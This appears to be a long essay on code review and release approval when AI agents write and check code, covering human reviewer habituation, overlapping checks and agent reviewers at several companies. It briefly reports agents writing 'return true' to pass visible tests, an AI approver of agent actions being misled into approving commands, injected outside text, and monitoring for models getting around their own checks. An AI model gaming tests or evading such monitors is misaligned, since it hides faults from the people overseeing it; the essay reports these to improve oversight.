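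People also rely on one another to catch problems, which Sagan calls social shirking. A reviewer who knows that a database administrator will read the migration may skim it, while the administrator assumes that the reviewer has checked the logic. Suppose one reviewer working alone misses 40% of harmful changes. Two equally careful and independent reviewers would together miss 16%. If each relaxes because of the other and misses 60%, together they would miss 36%, only four percentage points less than one reviewer working alone. If each misses more than about 63%, the two together would miss more than that one reviewer.

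Finally, people who feel safer take bigger risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation. A team with a new reviewing agent might release larger changes or stop avoiding Friday releases. If the agent halves the share of harmful changes that get through but the team proposes twice as many harmful changes, customers see as many failures as before.

These are reasons to expect a problem, but few measurements support them. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guarded site on a computer and found support for two of the three effects, including the one from common failures. A simulation can show that an argument is consistent, but not that real guards behave that way. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's arguments prove only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that adding some might still help substantially, as Sagan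 had conceded.

No study of software approvals seems to have measured shirking directly. The change advisory boards in the FCA's review rarely rejected anything, which may be because members assumed that someone else had examined the details, or because most of the changes were good. An agent doesn't put in less effort because a colleague will look later, but the person who reviews after the agent might, and so might the author. So a team that adds an agent to its existing reviewers could lose some of those reviewers' attention without noticing, because it would still get every approval.

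### What to remove and what to keep

A check adds protection only by stopping harmful changes that the other checks miss. In the invented example with 20 invisible changes, the database administrator stops 50 harmful changes out of 100, but the tests or the reviewer also stop nearly all of those 50. Without the administrator, the number of harmful changes that reach customers rises from about 21 to between 22 and 23. Companies can drop approvals like this with little loss of protection, and DORA's findings on outside boards suggest that many companies have some.

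When two checks overlap, each can look dispensable while the other is in place. Removing only the reviewer would let through about 3 more harmful changes, but removing her after the administrator has gone would let through 7 or 8 more. If different managers decide on the two handovers, each may correctly report a small loss, even though the combined loss is far larger than either expected. Somebody should therefore assess all the planned handovers together.

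The opposite mistake is to replace a check with one that is better alone but misses the same harmful changes as the others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the shop already uses agents for its tests and database approval. As before, these miss 30% and 50% of harmful changes, and the same 20 in 100 are invisible to both. The code reviewer is a person who misses 40%, and her misses are independent of theirs.

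1. Of the 80 visible changes, 80 × 0.125 × 0.375, or about 4, get past both agents. With the 20 invisible ones, about 24 reach the reviewer.
2. She misses 40% of those, so 9 or 10 reach customers.
3. The shop replaces her with an agent that misses only 22%, but the same 20 are invisible to it.
4. It stops nearly all of the 4 visible changes and none of the 20, so about 20 reach customers.

The new reviewer's miss rate is close to half the old one's, but twice as many harmful changes get through. A company that compared only the two reviewers' overall miss rates on the same test set would have approved the handover.

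A company probably won't know these numbers precisely for its own checks, but it can ask which model, documents, test data and people each check relies on. If two checks rely on all the same things, the company can probably drop one. If only one approver ever talks to the warehouse, the company should find another way to get that information before she leaves, even if she misses many other problems.

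The count also treats every harmful change alike, although some would do enormously more damage than others. An approval that is the only check to stop one change in 100 adds little if that change would have misspelled a button label, but it may be worth keeping almost regardless of the effort it takes if the change would have deleted the orders table.

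## Keeping a human approver: when approval is still a check

Many organizations let agents do the work and keep a person to approve it. A human approver can provide a kind of check that a chain of agents lacks, but only if she would refuse a harmful change. Her approval rate doesn't show whether she would. Suppose agents at the online shop propose 1,000 changes, 20 of them harmful, and she approves 980. She may have rejected all 20 harmful changes, or she may have rejected 20 good ones and approved every harmful one.

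The usual worry is habituation, in which reviewers check less carefully after many uneventful approvals. It can affect anyone who approves things all day, including people who answer an agent's requests to run commands. Some companies now give that job to a second agent.

### Four hundred reviewers

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for habituation in public projects on GitHub. They studied all 400 people in their dataset who had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests between January and July 2025, a total of 11,429 reviews. They divided each person's reviews into tenths, from earliest to latest.

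| | Earliest reviews | Latest reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median wait for a review (first half and second half of each person's reviews) | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

People only left comments in the remaining reviews, so the low approval rates don't mean they rejected most of the code. Comments fell by 22%, and the wait became about 3.5 times as long.

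Comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second half shows a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers (52%) approved more over time, 28% approved less, and the rest didn't change.

The longer wait is measured from the opening of the pull request to the review. It includes time when nobody was looking at the request, so it doesn't show that reviewers read for longer. Yu and colleagues think that queues grew while people spent less time reading, but they had no record of reading time.

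### Tired reviewers or better agents?

The obvious alternative explanation is that the agents improved. Their makers updated them during 2025, and reviewers should approve more code when it is better.

For one comparison, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 37.8% of human-written code and 30.7% of agent-written code. By June, their approval rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, and by July, their rate for agent-written code had risen to 41.7%. So reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. But the agents may have improved, which would also raise only their approval rate. Developers may also have started giving agents the easy jobs and keeping the hard ones, which would raise one rate and lower the other even if reviewers read as carefully as before.

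The size of agent-written changes stayed flat, so reviewers weren't just approving shorter ones. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval better than the date did. If better agents were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more. This is some evidence for habituation, but the effects of experience and date are hard to separate because every reviewer gains experience over time. Among the few people who had reviewed several agents often enough to compare, approvals rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Devin and Codex. That also suggests the reviewers changed, although all three products may have improved.

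Yu and colleagues put most weight on the comments. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most, and the paper argues that people who had merely gained justified trust would have kept inspecting as closely. I don't find this convincing, because a reviewer who finds less wrong has less to write. Some of the lost comments may also have been instructions to the agent rather than criticism, and a better agent needs fewer instructions. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used the same collection of agent-written pull requests and found that 26% of human comments on them were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests in the same projects.

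Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of how many harmful changes got through, but say that the practical outcome is the same whichever explanation is right. The outcome may differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents used to propose 10 harmful changes a month and the reviewer missed 40% of them, so 4 reached customers. If the agents now propose 5 and she misses 60%, only 3 do. Customers are better off even though she has become a weaker check. The danger is that the company keeps relying on her as before when it switches to a different agent or gives the old one harder work.

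In September, Yu, Liu and Zhang reanalyzed the same 11,429 reviews in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026). They found the same rise in approvals, which they described as small and gradual, but this isn't independent confirmation because the data are the same. They also analyzed the wording of 10,104 comments, expecting reviewers who had stopped paying attention to write vaguer or more repetitive ones. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but by four common measures the wording was no vaguer or more repetitive than before, and the comments stayed about the same length.

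A more sensitive measure, which compares the meaning of sentences, did show changes in people's comments, though they differed from person to person. Yu and colleagues think a company could use this measure to monitor its reviewers. But a program that used it to recognize later comments scored 0.74, and one that always guessed "later" would have scored 0.71. Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were, so a manager who waits for the comments to get worse would probably notice too late.

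### More reviews, but by whom?

Agarwal and colleagues found what looks like the opposite trend in 2,860 public projects, which they followed until February 2026. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, which is roughly the share for human-written ones. Among projects that merged agents' code, the share that had reviewed none of it fell from a third in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

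Both trends can be real. Agarwal and colleagues checked whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu's team tracked how individual reviewers behaved, and the two study periods overlap by only about three months. A project that once merged agents' code unread may now require approval for every change, and its reviewers may be reading less closely each month.

The more difficult question is who did the reviewing. Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged pull requests by the people who took part in the review:

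| Who took part in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who had invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

(The first row is higher than 14% because these figures give every project equal weight and include the early months, when reviews of agents' code were rarer.)

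Whether agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the person who invoked it counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agent-written changes had independent review (the sum of the last three rows). The figure for human-written changes is 48% (the sum of the last two rows), so agents' code appears to get more independent review. If the agent is a tool, the person who invoked it is the author checking her own work, and only 25.4% of agent-written changes had an independent reviewer, about half the human figure.

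Which count to use depends on what might be wrong with the change. Suppose a developer at the shop asks an agent to rename "cust" to "customer_id". If the agent misspells the new name, she is a reasonably independent check, because the mistake isn't hers. But if the rename would stop the warehouse from printing labels, the mistake is in her request, so she is no longer an independent check. She will see what she asked for and approve it. A colleague who remembers that the warehouse relies on the old name might question the request.

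A company that wants protection against both kinds of mistake should therefore count only approvals from someone who neither wrote the change nor asked for it. It should also count approvals without comments separately. Duma and colleagues had to treat every pull request without comments as unreviewed because they could not tell from the public record whether someone had read it.

### Why people read less closely

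To explain such trends, Agarwal and colleagues built a theory from what practitioners write about reviewing agents' code. They used language models to sort 3,100 blog posts and online discussions, then worked out by hand how the factors in them might affect one another. Three of those factors reduce the depth or value of a review.

Volume is the simplest. Besides making people skim, it tires them and lowers their motivation to review well.

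Agents also write code that looks professional. Reviewers have long treated untidy code as a sign that the author was careless, but an agent's mistakes appear in tidy code. One practitioner wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard".

The third factor is lost intent. A reviewer can ask a colleague why the code works as it does and compare the answer with what the code does. If nobody worked out the reason for an agent's design, the reviewer has to reconstruct it and may have nothing reliable to check the code against, in which case she finds fewer problems even when she reads carefully.

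The theory also includes skepticism as a counterweight. A reviewer who expects subtle mistakes reads more closely and takes longer. The whole theory is a set of proposals drawn from opinions, which Agarwal and colleagues present for others to test.

In one experiment, reported in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants decided whether to accept a suggested code revision. They accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Telling them that an AI or a person had written the revision had no clear effect, so a label saying "written by AI" is probably not enough to make reviewers careful.

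Reviewers say they are stricter with code written by agents. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (*Plausible Is Not Enough*, 2026), 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code. If some doubt remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Some behavioral evidence is consistent with these answers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds of human review for AI-generated code. But more rounds can also mean that the code needed more correction, and the survey respondents may not know how closely they read at the end of a long day.

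### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated result too much. As *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it, reviewers stop maintaining their own understanding of the task and so fail to notice when the result is wrong. Automation bias can affect a reviewer's first approval, whereas habituation develops over many approvals. Replacing a habituated reviewer may help, but the new reviewer can have automation bias too.

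In code review, the bias could come from the agent's code, its description of the change or another agent's review. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports a small test of the last of these, in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs, sometimes with an automatically generated review. According to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the generated reviews redirected the developers' attention. When they had a generated review, they found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they neither saved time nor felt more confident.

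This shows that a list of findings influences where people look, though it doesn't prove automation bias, since the developers didn't find fewer serious problems either. If the shop's agent reports five untidy variable names, the reviewer may spend her time on those and never think about the warehouse. A team could ask her to write down her own concerns before she opens the agent's review. That takes little effort, though I know of no study that has tested it on code.

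### How many changes can people review?

In remarks collected by Agarwal and colleagues, one practitioner says a careful review takes 45 minutes, and another describes an engineer with 200 AI-generated pull requests in a sprint, which often lasts two weeks. Reviewing all 200 at that pace would take 150 hours, but two working weeks have about 80. An engineer who did nothing else would have about 24 minutes for each pull request, or less than four if she spent six hours a week on review, as developers did in Czerwonka's estimate.

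A manager can do the same calculation for a team. Suppose five reviewers can each spend six hours a week on review. That is 30 hours, enough for 40 careful reviews. If agents open 120 pull requests a week, careful reviewers will fall behind by 80 a week. After a month more than 300 would be waiting, so the team will have to change something before then.

To compare the options, suppose 6 of the 120 changes are harmful, a careful 45-minute review misses 40% of harmful changes, and a 15-minute review misses 70%. These numbers are invented.

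| What the shop does | Reviewers' time per week | Harmful changes that get past review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews all 120 carefully | 90 hours | 2.4 |
| Gives each of the 120 a quarter of an hour | 30 hours | 4.2 |
| Reviews 40 carefully, chosen at random, and approves the rest unread | 30 hours | 4.8 |
| Reviews the 40 riskiest carefully, which include 5 of the 6 harmful ones | 30 hours | 3.0 |
| Lets agents propose only 40, of which 2 are harmful | 30 hours | 0.8 |

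In this example, sorting by risk is worthwhile only if the 40 chosen changes include more than 3 of the 6 harmful ones. Otherwise, the shop would do better to skim everything. The approach in the last row lets through the fewest harmful changes but delivers only a third of the 120. That may be acceptable if many of them were changes nobody much wanted, such as a tidier column name.

A company that doesn't choose is likely to end up in the second row. Its policy still requires a person to review every change, and its approval log records a human review for each one.

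### How a check decays without a decision

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a similar decline at NASA. In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board, because a rubber seal in a booster rocket had failed. Engineers had documented damage to these seals on earlier flights. But the shuttle came back each time, and over the years experts came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

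Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes it as a process in which departures from safety rules become ingrained through production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture. It doesn't require anyone to be reckless. After the shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003, Vaughan worked on the official investigation, which found close parallels with Challenger. Experts had grown used to foam breaking off the fuel tank.

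At the shop, the check might start to lapse on a busy day, when the reviewer skims a migration because it looks like last week's. Nothing goes wrong, so she skims the next one too. Six months later, a new colleague learns the job by watching her and assumes the shop reviews migrations by skimming them. Nobody has decided to drop the check, and the written policy hasn't changed.

A run of approvals with no harmful changes is weaker evidence of careful review than it seems. If 2% of an agent's changes are harmful, a reviewer who approves 50 without reading them still has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) that all 50 are harmless.

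In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why such changes tend to go in one direction. He wrote that people have some freedom in how they do a job, within limits of cost, effort and safety. If the work costs too much, the company fails, and if it takes too much effort, people can't keep up. Managers try to cut costs and workers try to save effort, so both push the work toward the safety limit. People usually notice high costs and long hours at once, but they may not find the safety limit until they cross it.

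One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the business had made separate decisions about passenger numbers, cargo, schedules and docking, each trying to save time or money. None of them could see how much the others had already reduced the safety margin. The social shirking that Sagan described could have the same effect in a release pipeline, as each team relies on the others' checks.

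Rasmussen describes safety campaigns as a force that pushes back against this drift. This suggests a reminder to "review carefully" will work for a while, but the pressure toward less effort will remain after people forget it. Giving each reviewer fewer changes removes some of that pressure.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply these ideas to the companies that build the most advanced AI models. They identify four mechanisms, and each has an equivalent in an ordinary software team:

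- Production pressure reverses the burden of proof. The reviewer has to show that a change is dangerous, when the author should have to show that it is safe.
- People treat past success as proof of safety, as in the run of 50 approvals.
- Information about safety doesn't reach the people who need it. The reviewer may never hear that a change she approved caused an incident, because another team repaired it.
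- Oversight becomes less independent. A developer who is responsible for delivering a feature may also be the only person who approves the agent's work on it.

The paper's account of the Boeing 737 MAX is a useful warning about gradual handovers. The software that contributed to two crashes began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more authority in steps, and each time an assessment found the change acceptable. A company could extend an agent's authority in the same way, letting it approve documentation, then tests, then billing code.

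Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy, and they chose three cases that ended in disaster. As they say, such cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in five industries, including aviation and healthcare. I think their ideas are more useful to a software team as a reason to test its approvals than as a prediction that those approvals will fail.

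### Tests a manager can run

The most direct test is to add a known fault to an ordinary change and send it to the reviewer in the usual way. The release system must block the change even if she approves it, and someone should tell her about the fault as soon as she has decided. Past incidents are a good source of faults, because invented ones will probably include too many simple coding slips. The shop should include at least one change like the column rename, which looks correct but breaks something in another repository.

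Twenty seeded faults are enough to detect a serious failure, but not a small decline. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, their true detection rate for such faults could be from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 2, the true rate is very unlikely to be above 32%, and the company shouldn't rely much on their approval to catch faults. Reviewers should know that the tests take place, but not when. Managers should follow Fagan's rule and keep the results out of appraisals, or reviewers will start rejecting anything that looks unusual.

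An easier test uses the times in the approval log. The gap between one person's successive approvals often sets an upper limit on how long they spent reading the later change, which the log doesn't record. If someone approved twelve substantial changes in a quarter of an hour, they can't have read them all in that time. They may have read some earlier and approved them together, so the manager should ask before drawing conclusions.

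Yu and colleagues suggest auditing long runs of approvals by one reviewer. The length that should prompt an audit depends on how often that person normally approves. Someone who approves 90% of changes has about a 12% chance of approving any given 20 in a row, so a run of 20 means little. The chance of approving 50 in a row is about half a percent. For someone who normally approves 98%, that chance is 36%, so even a run of 50 is unremarkable. In the audit, a colleague who doesn't know the original decisions reviews ten changes from the run, and the manager looks at any serious problem that only the colleague found.

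They also recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many agent-written changes, but they didn't test whether this works. People who are new to a part of the code give less useful comments, so the shop could rotate the work among three people who already know the orders table. If the new reviewer starts to reject changes that her predecessor would have approved, the team should find out why before she gets used to such changes too.

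If reviewers do badly in these tests, the manager should first check their workload, because someone with four minutes per change may be reviewing as well as anyone could. The shop can then send them fewer changes and repeat the test. If that doesn't help, it should record the changes they approve as unreviewed, so the people who run the canary release know nobody has effectively checked the code before them.

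## Using an agent as the reviewer: what it catches and misses

If people approve agents' code without really checking it, a company might do better to have an agent review it instead. Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, made the fullest case for this in June 2026. He thinks companies should stop requiring human review for most changes.

### The case against human review

Monperrus argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost. An agent can read the whole file, the tests, the documentation and the history of every function a change touches. It can then write a fix and run the tests, at any hour and without getting tired.

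He also argues that human review of agents' code gives false assurance. An agent can write hundreds of lines that look consistent but contain a subtle error. A person who reads only the changed lines is unlikely to notice the error, and approves the change because the code looks right and the tests pass.

The argument about false assurance is only partly convincing. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approve more of agents' code over time, but nobody has measured how many harmful changes they let through. Monperrus relies on a paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, but its figures don't show that reviewers miss bugs. He also says that some errors are invisible until someone runs the full tests, but most teams run the tests automatically and use human reviewers to catch the errors that the tests miss.

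Monperrus's evidence that agents find defects as well as people do was thin. The studies he cites for the quality of automated comments date from 2022 and 2023, and in an earlier draft he listed a comparison with human reviewers among the research still to be done. Newer results support his claim better. *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), Four Signals' summary of an article in The New Stack, reports that OpenAI's review models reach a "superhuman" level on benchmarks for both correctness and security.

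Monperrus accepts that an agent can miss defects and approve a change without saying it was unsure. His main answer is to run several independent agents, perhaps with different models and instructions, and merge a change only if they agree. He also accepts that a model may overlook the kinds of security fault it tends to write, and he would use models that specialize in security to review for those. How much several agents help depends on how often they miss the same faults, which the earlier draft also listed as an open question.

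Giving reviewing agents different instructions probably adds little, judging by the results of Nogueira and colleagues on code writing, but using different models adds more. In Song's experiment, the findings of separate reviews by the same model overlapped by 52%, and those of different models by 37% to 46%. Paddo had a second model review 51 changes that Claude had already passed, and it found a serious bug in 29 of them. These figures come from one developer's logs, and another review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs.

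Requiring every agent to agree also holds up more good changes. If three agents each wrongly object to 10% of good changes, and do so independently, together they hold up 27% of them. Adding agents doesn't help catch a fault that none of them has the information to recognize.

### How an agent reviews a change

The simplest kind of agent reviewer gets the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. This is fast, but the agent can't see how the change affects other code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI let the reviewing model for Codex, its coding agent, search the whole repository and run code, so that it could test a suspected problem before reporting it. The model then found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved it further.

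Other companies divide the work among several agents. Wang describes a system at Anthropic in which some agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and only the findings that pass the vote go to the code's author. Cloudflare uses specialist reviewers under a coordinating agent that removes duplicates and judges how serious each problem is.

All of these reviewers still need to know what the code is supposed to do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* points out that without an outside specification, an agent checks the code against itself rather than against what someone wanted. If a developer at the online shop asks for the wrong discount and the agent codes it as requested, a second agent that reads only the code has no reason to flag it.

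A reviewer can usually find more faults only by raising more false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues want their agent to post the findings that have the greatest value by this formula:

chance that the finding is right × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance that it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer needs 10 minutes to check a finding, and that a false alarm costs a further 20 minutes in distraction and lost trust. A finding is worth posting if the result is above zero, which gives a minimum chance for each kind of problem:

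| Problem (invented numbers) | Work saved if the finding is right | Worth posting if the chance that it is right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A typing error in a comment | 5 minutes | Never worth posting |
| A wrong refund on some orders | 2 hours | 21% |
| A migration that deletes the orders table | 40 hours | 1.2% |

An agent that reported only problems it rated as fairly certain would rightly leave out many small problems, but it would also leave out a disaster it rated as 10% likely.

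OpenAI chose to let its reviewer miss a few more faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that is often wrong. This makes sense when the agent advises a person who will also read the code. If the agent gives the approval, however, the code passes despite any suspected faults the agent leaves out. Developers can adjust this trade-off through written instructions, so a company that lets an agent approve changes should ask it to report more suspected faults than a company that only wants advice.

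### What OpenAI's reviewer found

By December 2025, OpenAI's agent was reviewing every pull request inside the company and more than 100,000 a day outside it. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Those comments led to code changes 46% of the time, compared with 53% for comments on human-written pull requests.

An author can act on a bad comment or ignore a good one, so these percentages don't show how often the reviewing agent was right. The gap may exist because the agent raised more false alarms on code written by agents. People may also care less about small faults in code they didn't write.

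Trębacz and colleagues also tested the agent on faults that an earlier reviewing model had found and people had confirmed. It found a larger share of these faults in human-written code than in code written by Codex, and its performance fell faster on Codex's code when it had less time to think. This could be because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and misses the same kinds of faults in both roles. Or Codex may have fixed its easy mistakes before submitting, leaving harder ones. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code so far, but they monitor the gap for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks.

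The test could include only known faults, so the score couldn't reflect any that the earlier model and the people had all missed, which are the faults that reach customers.

Testing on past incidents avoids part of this problem because each involves a change that got past the existing checks. According to OpenAI, the monitoring software company Datadog reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to incidents and ran Codex on each one. A repost of the account gives the result as more than ten useful catches, or about 22% of the incidents examined. That is a worthwhile addition to human review, but roughly four in five of the incidents would still have happened. The test can't show what the company would lose by removing human reviewers, because it leaves out every harmful change they stopped.

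All these tests used models that are now several months to a year old, and current ones probably find more.

### A fault that everyone missed

Anthropic had a fault in spring 2026 that neither people nor agents caught. In March, it had reported that its team of reviewing agents ran on nearly all its pull requests. It said the share of pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%.

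On 26 March, the company released a change to Claude Code that was supposed to save time by deleting the model's old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again at every later step, so Claude Code kept losing the reasons for what it was doing. Customers noticed that it had become forgetful and repetitive.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the change passed several human and automated reviews, two kinds of tests, automated verification and use by the company's employees. Two unrelated experiments hid the symptoms inside Anthropic. The company took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

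Anthropic later reran its review tool on the faulty pull requests, this time including the other repositories needed to understand them. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. One bug is weak evidence, but it suggests that both the model and the information it is given matter. The bug involved the interaction of three parts of the product, much as the shop's renamed column involves a warehouse service in another repository. Anthropic responded by letting its reviewer read additional repositories.

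Human review, agent review and tests can all fail on the same change, as they did with this bug. Since people missed it too, it is not an argument for keeping them as the only reviewers.

The same team's later figures, according to Wang, show that merged pull requests to Claude Code more than doubled from June to September, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reversals would have risen by a fifth. Reversals also leave out faults that nobody noticed and faults that the team repaired without undoing the change. The models and the release process were changing too, so the reviewer can't account for all of the improvement.

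### Rejecting good code

A reviewer that rejects correct code can cause faults as well as annoyance. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test by Mahmud in which twelve current models judged pairs of hardware designs, one correct and one faulty. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs but rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. If the shop's developers propose 980 good changes, a reviewer with the lowest of these rejection rates would hold up about 20, and one with the highest would hold up nearly 580.

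The low miss rates also may not hold for other tasks. In Song's experiment, two reviews by different models still missed 43% of the planted errors, although those models had to name each error, whereas Mahmud's judged self-contained designs. Results also depend on the programming language. One small model in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* found 33% of the bugs in Go code but only 13% of those in Python.

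More detailed instructions don't necessarily make a model a better reviewer. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that such instructions can make a model criticize correct code more often and defend a wrong judgment with a persuasive explanation.

A reviewing agent can do harm when another agent acts on its comments. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes 15 tasks that an agent had already solved. The reviewer commented on eight of the solutions, and in six cases it asked for more tests. A second agent then acted on the comments and broke one of the solutions by changing more than the comment required.

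Two agents can also keep creating work for each other. One pull request on the Claude Code team went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). In earlier work, Song found that repeated reviews by the same model raised false alarms by 62% without finding more errors, although Song no longer relies on that result.

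*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) judges a review by whether the final program is more correct than the first draft, and counts repairs and new faults separately. A company can do the same with its own changes instead of counting comments, which is a poor measure of whether a review improved the code.

### An agent that grants permission

Agents also ask for permission while they work, for example to use the network or change files outside their own folder. People soon tire of answering. At OpenAI, some employees had turned off the restrictions, and a sizable minority had allowed Codex to run any command beginning with "python".

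Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second agent that answers these requests. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can act freely, and the second agent judges any action that would go outside it. It considers what the user asked for and how much damage the action could do. OpenAI illustrates the result with 10,000 actions from its own use:

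- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no permission.
- The second agent reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7.
- After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

A person therefore had to answer 3 requests instead of 720. The high approval rate doesn't show whether the second agent would refuse a harmful request, just as it wouldn't for a human approver. OpenAI tested this with invented cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted by sending data somewhere, weakening security or doing something irreversible. The second agent denied 90.3% of them. It also denied 99.3% of cases in which outside text was meant to make Codex do something harmful.

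If all seven denied requests in the illustration were harmful, and the agent catches 90.3% of harmful requests in real work as it did in the test, it would have let through fewer than one harmful request in the 10,000 actions. At that rate, it would let through about 75 in a million actions. This estimate is rough because real requests may differ from the invented ones in the test, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

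OpenAI says the system doesn't guarantee security. In tests, people and AI systems found ways to mislead the second agent into approving commands, and the company was working on fixes. OpenAI also doesn't expect the system to catch a model that deliberately hides what it is doing, or anything harmful that happens inside the sandbox.

The second agent would have had a chance to stop the deletion at PocketOS, because the request to the cloud provider had to go over the network. It would be less useful at a company that left its production database accessible during ordinary work, as SaaStr had.

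### Rules that an agent can enforce

Cloudflare gives its reviewing agent written standards to check against. Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* describes a library of more than 60 documents that set out what engineers should or must do. Employees propose the standards, colleagues comment on them, and the person responsible for the relevant area approves them.

At first, the agent only reports violations of a new standard and lets the change through, so teams have time to adapt. Once Cloudflare enforces the standard, the agent withholds approval from changes that break any of its "must" rules. By August 2026, the agent had flagged close to 230,000 violations and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them, or about 7%. Reimann doesn't report how many of the findings were correct.

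Few people could apply 60 documents to every change, but an agent can try. When a rule is simple enough for an ordinary program to check, Cloudflare uses a program instead, which takes milliseconds rather than minutes.

Cloudflare also has an agent that reviews designs before anyone writes the code. It has reviewed almost 600 since May, and rated 6% of its findings critical and 65% major. This is interesting because human reviewers rarely stop a bad design once the code is finished. However, Reimann counts findings and doesn't count how many designs engineers improved.

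The method works only for knowledge that someone has written down. The shop could add a rule that nobody may rename a column in one step if another service reads it, but the agent could enforce the rule only if it could find out which services read the column.

OpenAI's AI security review has gone from advising to enforcing. Four Signals reports that it examines every engineer's pull request and can block one without a person's involvement. Letting an agent block changes adds a check and at worst delays good work. If the agent can also approve changes without a person's agreement, that removes a check.

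Other companies let agents decide which changes need a human reviewer. Vercel, a web hosting company, has a model label each change as high or low risk from its title, description and changed lines. Changes to payments or data integrity always go to a person, but tests, styling and code tidying might not. Vercel reports the result in *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. The shop's renamed column could plausibly get either label, since it looks like tidying but affects live data.

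Anthropic now sells a similar arrangement. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the beta release on 24 November. One agent reviews the pull request, another fixes problems and failing tests, and a third can approve the change. The customer writes a policy file that sets how many people must approve each kind of change and whether the author counts as one of them.

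Anthropic's *Claude Ship* advises customers to begin in an observation mode, in which the agent posts its decisions but approves nothing, and to switch it on when its decisions match those of their reviewers. This is a sensible start, but matching decisions is a weak test. If a reviewer approves 980 of 1,000 changes, an agent that approved everything would match her 98% of the time. Customers should check how the agent decided on the 20 changes she rejected, and send both the agent and the reviewer some changes with known faults.

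### A company that bans human review

StrongDM sells software that controls who can get into a company's systems. In February 2026, its three-person AI team published rules forbidding people to write or review code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes what the team does instead.

People on the team write step-by-step scenarios of how a customer would use the software, and hide them from the agents that write the code. The team learned that it needed hidden tests when agents wrote "return true", which passed the visible tests but did nothing useful. The agents also built working copies of services such as Slack and Jira, so the team can run thousands of these scenarios an hour without using the real services. An AI judge estimates how often a customer would get what they needed.

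This replaces review with a different kind of check, probably a better one for some faults. If the shop had a working copy of the warehouse service, renaming the column would break the shipping labels in a test, and nobody would have to remember the connection. But someone must know that the change could affect the warehouse before asking for a copy of its service.

The Stanford article's main criticism is that similar AI systems write the code and judge whether it works, so they may miss the same things. It also warns that if people go years without reading code, nobody may understand a failure. The article gives no figures on faults in StrongDM's products, so it is evidence that a team can work without human review, but not that doing so is safe.

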